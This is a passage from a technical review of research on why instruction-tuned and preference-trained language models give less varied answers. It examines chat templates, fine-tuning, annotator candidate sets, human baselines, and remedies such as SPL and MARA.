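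Think models reason before they answer, and the reasoning itself might cause every attempt to reach a similar answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave these models an empty reasoning block, which made them answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover in any of the cases, and conclude that training had built the collapse into the model's weights.

The paper's figures support the claim for most tasks. Averaged over the 12 tasks other than summarization, the final Think model's embedding distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. On PRISM, it went from 0.091 with reasoning to 0.102 without it, a tiny change compared with the base model's 0.408. But the three summarization tasks contradict the claim. Without reasoning, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, and from 0.092 to 0.167 on XSum.

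The summaries written without reasoning were also much worse. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, an AI judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time when Think reasoned first, and 50% of the time when it didn't. Some of the added variety probably comes from summaries being bad in different ways. The models had also never been trained to answer without reasoning, so the test can't show what a model trained that way would do.

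The chat template, another part of the format, has a larger effect. It places each request inside a fixed set of special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five assistants the same requests with the full template and as plain text. When they asked for a random piece of news 1,024 times, the plain request produced headlines on subjects including sports, health and politics, while nearly all the headlines produced with the template were about science.

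Across five models and nine tasks, requests without the template produced more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, removing the template doubled the embedding distance of Llama 3 8B's continuations from 0.19 to 0.38. Another of the five models, Tulu 3 8B SFT, had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference optimization. Its distance on the same stories also rose without the template, from 0.39 to 0.56, so the effect does not require preference optimization.

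Yun and colleagues then tested changes to the template. Diversity rose only modestly when they replaced the special markers with meaningless ones or with the plain words "user" and "assistant". Only a request with no dialogue structure restored most of the diversity. They also measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of an answer and found that it was lower with the template, so the model's likely choices were already narrower early in the answer.

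The template's markers may restrict what a model can write. Alternatively, they may cue habits that the model learned in fine-tuning, while a plain request looks more like the base model's training text. Yun and colleagues' retraining experiment helps separate these explanations. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B twice on the same data, once with the template and once without it. If the markers themselves were the restriction, the model trained without them should have kept its variety.

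| Embedding distance | Template in training and use | Template in training only | No template at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Short stories (ROCStory) | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Story endings (Story Cloze) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Explanations (ELI5) | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The last two columns are on a par only for the long stories and the explanations, although Yun and colleagues describe them that way overall. For the short stories and story endings, training without a template recovered less than a third of the difference. Most of the gain on those tasks seems to come from giving the model a request unlike the ones it saw in fine-tuning, which lets it avoid what it learned there.

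The quality scores fit this second explanation. The model trained with a template answered 39% of GSM8K problems correctly with the template and 24% without it, compared with 26% for the base model. On IFEval, it scored 31% with the template and 16% without it, compared with 18% for the base model. Dropping the template undid much of the effect of fine-tuning, both the loss of variety and the gain in skill. This may also be why Karouzos and colleagues found so little recovery, since their empty reasoning block presumably sat inside the usual template, which would still have triggered the fine-tuned behavior.

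### How imitation narrows a model

Supervised fine-tuning makes the example answers as probable as possible by minimizing −log π(y) for each example y. When a prompt has many examples, the loss is lowest for a model that gives each answer as often as the examples do, so a 60/40 split in the data stays 60/40. This objective has no equivalent of the exponent 1/β, which magnifies a majority in preference optimization, so a perfectly fitted model would be exactly as varied as its examples.

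The examples may be narrow, particularly if a few post-trained models wrote them. There is also usually only one example per prompt, so the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model gives that one answer every time. Only the limited length of training and what the model learns from other prompts prevent this.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the range of answers narrowed after fine-tuning across their tests. They attribute this to the model neglecting patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. Several of the models they fine-tuned, including OLMo-2-13B and Pythia-12B, had only been pretrained, so the narrowing in those models can't be a leftover effect of earlier preference optimization.

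Mathematical reasoning shows a similar pattern. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) found that during fine-tuning, the chance that a single attempt is right rose while the chance that at least one of k attempts is right fell, because the model was settling on one line of reasoning and one final answer per problem. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse the fall. However, all of the Olmo 3 models, including the base, solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the fall is not inevitable, at least on easy problems.

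Earlier work had attributed more of the collapse to rewards and preferences. In 2024, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured a series of models after each step of a controlled training run. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as attributing the collapse in creative tasks to the reward step. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) describe a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity but DPO reduced it. After DPO, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions got answers that all had essentially the same meaning.

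These findings need not conflict. On TruthfulQA, Olmo's Instruct line lost 8% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and 48% in DPO, much as in Liu's study. On the same questions, the Think line lost 66% in supervised fine-tuning and 13% in DPO. A researcher who studied only one line and generalized to the other would therefore blame the wrong stage for most of the loss.

### The lighthouse keeper

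Narrow data can't be the whole explanation, however, because models overuse some things that are rare in their data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and an Olmo model for a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. Of the 20,000 stories, 88% contained at least one of 11 words, which included "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse". Half of the stories had a lighthouse.

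Hamilton and Mimno then searched Olmo 3's training data for the source of the 11 words. The words were rare in the pretraining text and in published novels. They were more common in the 78,958 stories used in post-training, but only 3,053 of these stories, under 4%, contained any of them. "Elias" appeared 53 times per million words in those stories and 2,428 times per million in the generated ones, so the model was not simply reproducing the proportions in its examples.

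The share of stories with at least one of the words rises from 3.0% in the supervised data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. The increase is suggestive because DPO and reinforcement learning magnify small advantages. But for DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. If lighthouses were equally common in the rejected answers, the comparisons would not directly train the model to favor them.

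It is also unclear which training stories to use as the baseline. Many are fan fiction about existing characters, and others have adult content. Someone who types "write a story" has asked for neither, so the relevant figure is the share of answers to similarly open requests that feature lighthouses, and it may be well above 4%. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that alignment training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, which would leave the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice, but they have not tested this.

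### Annotators choose from what they are shown

To produce preference data, annotators usually choose the best of two to four answers written by one or more language models, rather than describing their ideal answer. If the candidates all take the same approach, the annotators' choices provide no information about people who would have wanted a different one.

This can be stated exactly with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose a reward model scores an answer as r(y) = w·t(y) + u(y), where t(y) is 1 if the answer appeals to tradition and 0 if it doesn't, and u(y) covers everything else. When neither answer appeals to tradition, w drops out of the difference, so such comparisons can't help estimate w, however many are collected.

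*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as asking for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers: two took opposite sides on some value, and one was balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's usual answer.

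The main analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which prioritize individual autonomy. In every country, people were spread widely over both dimensions, with the largest group near the middle.

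The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 current models and had GPT-4o classify the answers, which it did correctly 80% to 91% of the time. In English, all 21 models gave almost entirely secular and self-expressive answers. These matched 41% of human preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues calculated this figure by taking the lowest score of any model on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. It therefore measures how many people share the models' general leaning, rather than how many were satisfied with the answers. The main analysis also left out all cases where someone chose the default Llama answer. The leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

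Sampling several answers helped surprisingly little. When the researchers drew four answers at temperature 1, as someone collecting preference data might, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%. Only about 8% of random pairs would then contrast a traditional answer with another kind, and the other 92% would be useless for estimating w.

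A shortage of candidates better explains why a leaning persists than where it came from. If annotators never compare traditional answers with secular ones, their choices don't directly train the model to give traditional answers more or less often. Preference optimization then leaves the existing imbalance in place, even if most users would have wanted it corrected.

### Contrasting candidates on purpose

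Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose negatively-correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. They ask one model to write all four candidates at once and tell it that the four should represent diverse values, without naming any. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. At the 4% rate above, it would take about 23 independent answers to have a 60% chance of getting a traditional one. The models evidently could write such answers but rarely did so by default.

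To test whether better candidates lead to better learning, the researchers built three versions of a preference dataset from the opening prompts of PRISM. In the first, one Llama model wrote the candidates independently. In the second, the candidates were PRISM's originals, from 21 models. In the third, one Llama model wrote contrasting candidates. GPT-4o played an annotator who held one of the four values and always chose the answer closest to it. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and also tried putting ten example choices in the prompt.

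Models fine-tuned with independently written candidates expressed the target value better than the originals only about as often as chance, while those fine-tuned with contrasting candidates did so about 70% to 90% of the time. The improvement extended to secular and self-expressive values, which the models already favored, because learning a preference also requires examples of its opposite.

The failure of the second dataset is the most surprising result, because 21 models seem like a broad range of sources. It is in tension with the advice of Karouzos and colleagues to collect demonstrations from more teachers. More sources probably help with style and phrasing, where models differ, but they add little on a dimension where all the models share the same tendency.

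These experiments show that contrasting candidates make a preference learnable, but not that they make a model more varied. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so no human confirmed the improvement. Each trained model also learned a single value from a perfectly consistent annotator, whereas a real dataset combines the preferences of people who disagree. Contrasting candidates can put the minority's view into that data, but standard preference optimization with a small β would still magnify the majority's preference.

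The researchers then used the new method to collect real choices for their Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first round of each conversation, annotators chose among three contrasting answers and one default answer. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidates, so splits in opinion are visible in the data. PRISM and HH-RLHF have only one annotator per prompt, so a split appears in their data as a win for one side.

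## How much of the measured loss is real

Measured variety falls when a base model is turned into an assistant, but some researchers doubt that this is much of a loss. The missing answers may have been wrong, or one long answer may now cover what several short ones used to. Many tests also lack a sensible baseline because they don't measure how varied people's own answers would be.

### Discarding wrong answers

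A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong in different ways. A model that stops making mistakes loses that variety, which is not worth restoring. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of Olmo 3's lost diversity came from eliminating errors, using six tasks on which a program can check the answers. They computed the embedding distance among all 16 answers to a problem, then among only the correct answers when there were at least two. Dividing the drop in the second distance by the drop in the first gives the share of the loss that remains when errors are excluded.

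On IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, 83% of the lost variety was among answers that did what the user asked. The share among correct answers was 57% to 64% on three mathematics tests, 38% on the coding test MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval, where nearly all the lost variety was among programs that didn't work.

Both extremes need some caution. IFEval checks only whether an answer meets constraints on its format, so a rambling answer can count as correct, and part of the 83% may be an improvement that the test doesn't measure. The HumanEval figure would rest on little data if the base model seldom wrote two correct programs for the same problem.

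The narrowing among correct answers matters in practice because engineers often sample many answers to a problem and take the most common one, which helps less when the answers are all alike. On an algebra test, Olmo Think with its reasoning suppressed and the Olmo RL-Zero model rewarded for mathematics were each right about 49% of the time at the first attempt, but RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as diverse. Majority voting added 7 points to Think's score and 15 to RL-Zero's. On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often a misconception.

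Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety has little practical value unless the outputs are good enough to use. They prepared 108 programming tasks that describe a program's input but leave open what the program should do with it, and had each model generate 32 programs per task. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two valid programs as the same if they returned the same outputs.

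Shypula and colleagues scored programs written by language models on a combination of validity and variety. Models trained on preferences scored higher than models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning accounted for most of the gain, and the difference for DPO alone was not significant. But among valid programs, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more, so their higher combined score came from writing more valid programs.

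The combined score for programs treats a working program and a broken one as fully different, so a model that wrote the same working program half the time and broken code the other half would score about 0.5. The comparison among valid programs avoids this problem.

Shypula and colleagues found a similar pattern in short stories. An AI judge rated each story's quality and each pair's similarity from 0 to 1, and a pair's score was its two quality ratings multiplied by each other and by one minus the similarity. If one model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2, a pair scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If another model's stories have a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6, a pair scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.32, even though the stories differ half as much. In the experiment, the preference-trained models had the higher combined scores, but the judge also rated their stories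 as more similar.

Preference optimization does reduce diversity among valid programs, which is the relevant comparison for judging whether it narrows what a model does well. The preference-trained model is still probably the better choice for someone who needs a fixed number of usable stories, but the fine-tuned one might be better for someone who can easily discard broken programs.

### Variety inside a single answer

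An assistant usually writes longer answers than a base model, so each answer can contain more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this accounts for much of the apparent loss of diversity. They say training filters out unhelpful text and combines the useful points from several base-model answers into one.

One study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, which are now several generations old, on 434 short questions about disputed topics and 50 open-ended requests. On the disputed questions, the average answer grew from 37 words in the base version to 412 in the chat version. Vocabulary overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, so diversity fell by this measure.

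To find out what was missing from the chat model's answers, Lake and colleagues sampled five base model answers for each one. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat answer covered each base answer and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. The base answers that the chat model failed to cover were mostly unhelpful. One of them was a block of data in a computer format.

GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model presented both sides far more often and its stance varied less between runs. Lake and colleagues accept that distributional pluralism fell but argue that Overton pluralism rose.

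Some of the uniformity appears without further training. Putting three example questions and answers in the base model's prompt raised vocabulary overlap on the open-ended requests from 0.11 to 0.24, more than half the way to the chat model's 0.34. Long answers on one subject tend to share more words, so length may explain part of this increase. Length can't be the only factor, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest overlap on the disputed questions even though its answers were only 98 words long.

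The weak point of the coverage test is its judge. GPT-4 rated both helpfulness and coverage, and it may rate an answer as helpful because the answer reads like a typical assistant's. An unusual but defensible view would then be scored as poor text that the chat model was right to drop. The test could also count a view as missing only if the base model expressed it in at least one of five attempts. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing a model's coverage with views that people support, and checking AI judges against human ones, especially on perspectives that may be unfamiliar to the AI. They add that the result depends on who proposed the views and who decided which were defensible.

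Even a reply that covers every view doesn't show how many people hold each one. A reply that fairly presents broad expansion of car-free streets, expansion with exemptions, and no change would be equally complete in a city split 50/30/20 and in one split 90/9/1. Asking again doesn't reveal the shares either, because the model gives much the same overview every time. If a researcher used the model to simulate a poll, every simulated resident would present all three positions instead of choosing one.

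Coverage and shares therefore need separate measures. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) applies both to book reviews. Its coverage measure is the percentage of human reviewers' topics that appear at least once in a model's reviews, and its share measure is the divergence between the proportions in which people and models discuss those topics. In the best setting, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics, but the divergence was still 0.11, where 0 is an exact match.

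A reply that presents every side does not necessarily make people feel represented. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that a model's score for covering viewpoints falls moderately as its political neutrality rises. Their benchmark's question may explain part of this. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), the benchmark's judge estimates whether a single user would feel that the whole response represents their view, which often favors a reply that takes one stance. The paper changes the question to whether the response includes the user's perspective. A model that always presents both sides could score badly on the original question and well on the revised one.

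Presenting both sides is also sometimes a mistake. For example, one of the disputed questions in Lake and colleagues' test was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

Jiang and colleagues, whose project collected 25 human ratings per answer, also produced some of the best-known evidence that assistants give uniform answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and sampled 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues called this the Artificial Hivemind. In their main example, a request for a metaphor about time, they reported that the answers formed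 two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) checked these claims using new answers from 15 models and 2,150 of the original project's answers to the metaphor request. The two clusters came from a plot that reduces each embedding to two dimensions. In the new data, those dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Three clustering methods applied to fuller versions of the embeddings found more than two clusters for each of 12 topics. The counts differed widely between methods, ranging from 4 to 52, so the analysis rules out two clusters but does not establish how many there are. The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper instead describes "two visually prominent regions" of the plot.

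Schaeffer and colleagues then had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, record what each answer compared time to, instead of using embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones, while the weaver appeared in 13.6% of the new answers and 3.3% of the original ones. The original description was wrong, but the corrected one implies little more variety. Among the new answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, compared with the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give.

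Much of the remaining variety came from 132 answers that offered a menu of several metaphors, mostly written by five of the models. These fit Lake and colleagues' argument well, since the alternatives appear within one answer. Time was also a convenient choice of topic for showing uniformity. Of the 12 topics, it had the most similar answers within each model. (Rewording the prompt did increase the spread of the embeddings.)

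The second criticism concerns the similarity threshold of 0.8. As a reference point, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between answers to different requests, which is only about 0.1. Such answers have no subject in common, as with a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen. Compared with them, any two sensible answers to the same request look nearly identical, whether people or models write them.

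Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline of paired answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. The share of pairs above 0.8 was 20% when an AI model labelled the ideas and 32% when a clustering method separated them. A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

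Some excess similarity remains under the stricter baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The ratio is rough because the 61% covers pairs from the same model, while the stricter baseline pools many models. The effect persists in newer models, which had an average within-model similarity of 0.805 in Schaeffer and colleagues' own data.

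The excess shows that models often repeat an idea, but people do that too. If 80% of people compared time to a river, both answers would use that metaphor in 64% of pairs. The metaphor is at least as old as Heraclitus, so a model that uses it often may be copying human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this with a small crowdsourced sample, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use it as a baseline.

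In another of the original measurements, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about 8 different models on average. The number would be 1 if every model had a completely distinct style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to 1 than to 22, but here too, nobody knows what the number would be for 25 different people.

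Neither study compares the assistants with their base models, so the results show how uniform the assistants are but can't show how much variety their training removed.

### Comparing models with people

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, built the kind of baseline that the Hivemind studies lack. They randomly split people's answers to a task into two equal groups and used one as the reference. They then counted how many reference answers had a close neighbor in the other human group, and how many had one among the same number of model answers. Answers counted as close if they were within the median distance, in embedding space, from a reference answer to its 15th-nearest neighbor. This baseline accounts for the similarity that comes from answering the same request, which affects people's answers as well as models'.

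The study tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks: listing uses for a rope, naming ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The table shows the average share of reference answers that each group covered.

| Task | Models, temperature 0.3 | Models, temperature 1 | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% |
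| Ten unrelated words | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% |

Every model covered less than the human group did on every task, at both temperatures. The gap was widest for unusual human answers, those far from the center of the reference group. Models also stayed within the reference group's range more often than the human group did, 94% to 98% of the time compared with 90% to 93%. On these tasks, the models' answers are more typical than people's, and the river metaphor's long history can't explain that difference.

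The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The models' coverage of rope uses averaged 21% of the human group's under a stricter definition of "close" and 60% under a looser one. The fan fiction comparison also isn't properly matched, because the models wrote complete stories from a short prompt, while the human texts were passages of the same length from a fan fiction site, written for other fans.

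Embedding distance also works better for phrases than for stories. Human and AI raters judged 77% of the matched pairs of uses for a rope clearly similar, compared with 23% of the unmatched pairs. For story events, they judged 32% of the matched pairs and 11% of the unmatched pairs clearly similar, so two passages can count as close while telling quite different stories.

Whether people or models look more varied can depend on the measure. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and models on the same three tasks. People spread their words most evenly on two tasks and came second to one setting of Gemini 2.5 on the third. But on a measure of how much a few repeated terms dominate, people were average on all three.

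### What a sound measurement needs

A matched human sample is the most important requirement. Researchers should give the model and many people the same request with the same length limit, asking each person once and sampling the model once per person. Fifty answers from one person would be a poor standard, because that person would start repeating themselves too. On contested questions, the sample must also represent a named population, because otherwise there are no shares of opinion for the model to match. Researchers also have to make sure that people wrote the answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues' abandoned pilot shows.

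The score needs testing against human judgment. Schaeffer and colleagues propose asking people which answers express the same idea, then checking which automatic measure matches their judgments and at what threshold. They say no measure has yet passed such a test across the range of requests that claims of diversity loss now cover.

The comparison should also include the model at each stage of training, which Yang and colleagues' study of instruction-tuned models does not. A base model may be more varied than people because it makes so many errors. If so, the first part of the narrowing would bring the model closer to the human level of variety, and only narrowing below that level would be a loss by that standard.

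## What happens when a suspected cause is removed in training

If one of these explanations is right, removing the suspected cause and retraining the model should restore variety. Researchers have tried this with the objective, the choice of training pairs, the reward and the fine-tuning data. The results are useful to engineers but are weaker evidence about causes, because a remedy can work even if its target wasn't the original cause. For example, rewarding a model for variety would make its answers more varied whether the original loss came from annotators, the objective or narrow fine-tuning data.

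*ECHO* (2026) studies a different failure, in which preference optimization collapses a model's vocabulary. It traces the failure to a shift in the model's final internal state that is the same at every position in the text and for both preferred and rejected answers. The training loss compares the two answers, so it barely penalizes a shift they share. Hiding the shift from the loss and penalizing it directly prevented the collapse, even with up to three times the base amount of training. This is a sharper test of a suspected cause than most remedies for diversity collapse provide, because the intervention changed little else.

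### Giving entropy its own weight

Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), splits the KL penalty and gives its two parts separate weights, η for entropy and β for the pull towards the reference model. Setting η equal to β gives back the standard objective. The optimum is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp(r(y)/η), so if a share p of annotators prefers y₁ to y₂, the odds between the two answers become

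π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]^(β/η) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/η).

With η at 1, the second factor is the annotators' own odds. An 80/20 split among annotators stays 80/20, apart from the reference model's influence in the first factor, which is now much weaker. If, as before, 80% of annotators prefer an answer that the reference model gives only 10% of the time, the standard objective with β at 1 would give that answer 31% of the time. SPL with η at 1 and β at 0.1 would give it 76% of the time. Even a millionfold difference in probability under the reference model, which is common between long answers, shrinks to a fourfold one.

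There is also a version without a separate reward model, which minimizes

−log σ( η log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − β log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

The ratio η/β works like a temperature for whole answers, because SPL's optimum is DPO's optimum raised to the power β/η and rescaled. Ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, and small errors then accumulate. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a stray token from 0.01% to 1% at each step, the chance that a 200-token answer contains one rises from 2% to 87%.

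Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH-RLHF preference data with β at 0.1 and ratios from 1 (plain DPO) to 11. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine comparisons. Its advantage over sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens was smaller, and it beat all of them in six of the nine.

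In the samples, the DPO model wrote about a Dr. Amelia and her father both times it was asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative. At a ratio of 2, the SPL model wrote about a Dr. Alanna and her mother, then a Dr. Emma Hughes and her sister, but the second story became incoherent when someone called Brenden appeared without explanation. At the same ratio, the SPL model's agreement with political statements also varied more than the DPO model's, over 32 answers to each of 60 statements. The spread was similar to that of DPO at a temperature of 1.4, but DPO's answers at that temperature were partly gibberish.

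Quality fell as the ratio rose, and the best settings were between DPO and proportional shares. With β at 0.1, proportional shares require a ratio of 10, near the top of the range tested. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noise in the preference data caused the decline, because a setting that reproduces every minority preference also reproduces annotators' mistakes.

The team measured the effect more exactly in a separate experiment on mathematics problems. They trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model with DPO or SPL and sampled up to 128 solutions per problem.

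| GSM8K problems solved | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, ratio 1.1 | SPL, ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one attempt | 34% | 26% | 24% | 22% |
| Hard, at least once in 128 attempts | 49% | 54% | 58% | 43% |

More variety helped only when models made many attempts at hard problems, and only up to a point. With the addition of min-p sampling, which removes unlikely tokens, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard problems in MATH, another test.

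The theory also fits the experiment less well than it seems to. At a ratio of 11, the optimum raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1/11, which nearly erases the difference between a sensible next word and a random one. Since vastly more texts are nonsensical than sensible, the optimum would probably be mostly nonsense. The trained models never became mostly nonsensical, probably because SPL, like DPO, learns from recorded pairs, and nothing in training directly raises the probability of gibberish. The models were therefore probably far from the optimum, so we can't use the proof of proportional shares to infer how often they gave each answer.

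### Matching the annotators' shares exactly

Xiao and colleagues looked for a term R(π(y)) that, when added to the reward, makes the optimal model give each answer y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, these are the proportions that annotators' choices imply.

The search takes a few steps. Training maximizes Σ π(y)·[r(y) + R(π(y))], with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative for every answer must equal the same constant:

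r(y) + R(π) + π·R′(π) = constant.

At the desired optimum, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this in gives

R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π leaves

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants don't affect which model is best, because C₁ averages to itself and C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of possible answers. This leaves an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, which is SPL with η = 1 and β = 0, although the two teams derived it differently.

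Training with this entropy bonus and no reference model ruined OPT-1.3B's text. The damage to Llama-2-7B was milder, with a perplexity of 7.15 against 5.48 under the standard KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus where the reference model's probability is above a cutoff and the standard KL penalty below it, to discourage odd text. They tried cutoffs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Almost no complete answer has a probability that high, so the cutoff presumably applies to single tokens, whereas their proof concerns complete answers.

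To measure success, they sampled two answers to each prompt and compared how the language model and the reward model split their preference between the two answers. On Llama-2-7B with β at 1, the divergence between the two splits fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 with a cutoff of 0.3. On OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68 at the best setting.

Better matching did not clearly increase variety. In the same Llama-2-7B comparison, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method may concentrate on answers above the cutoff. But the average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254. If the entropy figures are averages per token, which seems likely given their size, the entropy of a whole answer rose from about 113 to about 200. Neither kind of entropy measures whether the answers differed in meaning. The matching score is also weak evidence of how often a model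 takes each side, because it compares the probabilities of only two particular texts.

### Making all good answers tie

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead of the penalty. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), makes good answers tie by raising the reward of the rarer ones. The increase needed is β times the gap in log-probability under the reference model, and MARA supplies it in four steps:

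1. Sample a batch of answers and score them.
2. Call an answer good if its reward reaches a threshold, such as a high percentile of the batch.
3. Among the good answers, take the one that the reference model finds most likely as the anchor, z.
4. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.

When the new reward is put into the formula for π*, π_ref(y) cancels, so every good answer has the same weight, π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β). The changes to the reward can be tiny. If two correct solutions both earn 1 and the reference model writes one of them 15 times as often, a bonus of 0.027 for the rarer one is enough to give them equal weight when β is 0.01.

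In the test that asked for a random 1 or 2, nearly every ordinary run had ended with a single number. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still formatted them correctly. This is a clear success for the remedy but not for one explanation over the other, because MARA also counteracts the feedback loop that may have made ordinary training overshoot its optimum. After subtracting the KL penalty, the net payoff for a good answer is

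r(z) + β log π_ref(z) − β log π(y),

so a good answer earns more the rarer it currently is. Among good answers, MARA is in effect an entropy bonus without the pull towards the reference model.

The results on ordinary chat were weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues also tested MARA under each direction of the KL penalty in the experiment where Qwen3-1.7B had lost little variety with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO.

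| | Before training | GRPO | RLOO | MARA, reverse KL | MARA, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 | 4.14 | 4.62 |
| Variety in meaning (embeddings) | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.193 |
| Score from a separate reward model | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.60 |

Given the standard errors, the only clear difference from the standard algorithms is in the forward-KL version's count of distinct answers. Neither version restored variety in meaning. On their project page, GX-Chen and colleagues write that MARA improves diversity "with no loss in quality, exactly as the theory predicts". The quality scores support the claim of no loss in quality, but the theory predicts a much larger gain in variety than this experiment found.

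Part of the problem may be that MARA equalizes the probabilities of texts, not ideas. If one idea has a thousand good wordings and another has ten, giving every wording equal probability makes the first idea a hundred times as likely. Consistent with this, a model that proposes molecules for drug design found slightly more high-scoring ones with MARA (6,834 against 6,569) but fewer broadly different structures (59 against 67). MARA also ignores differences in quality above the threshold, so an answer that barely qualifies is as likely at the optimum as the best one.

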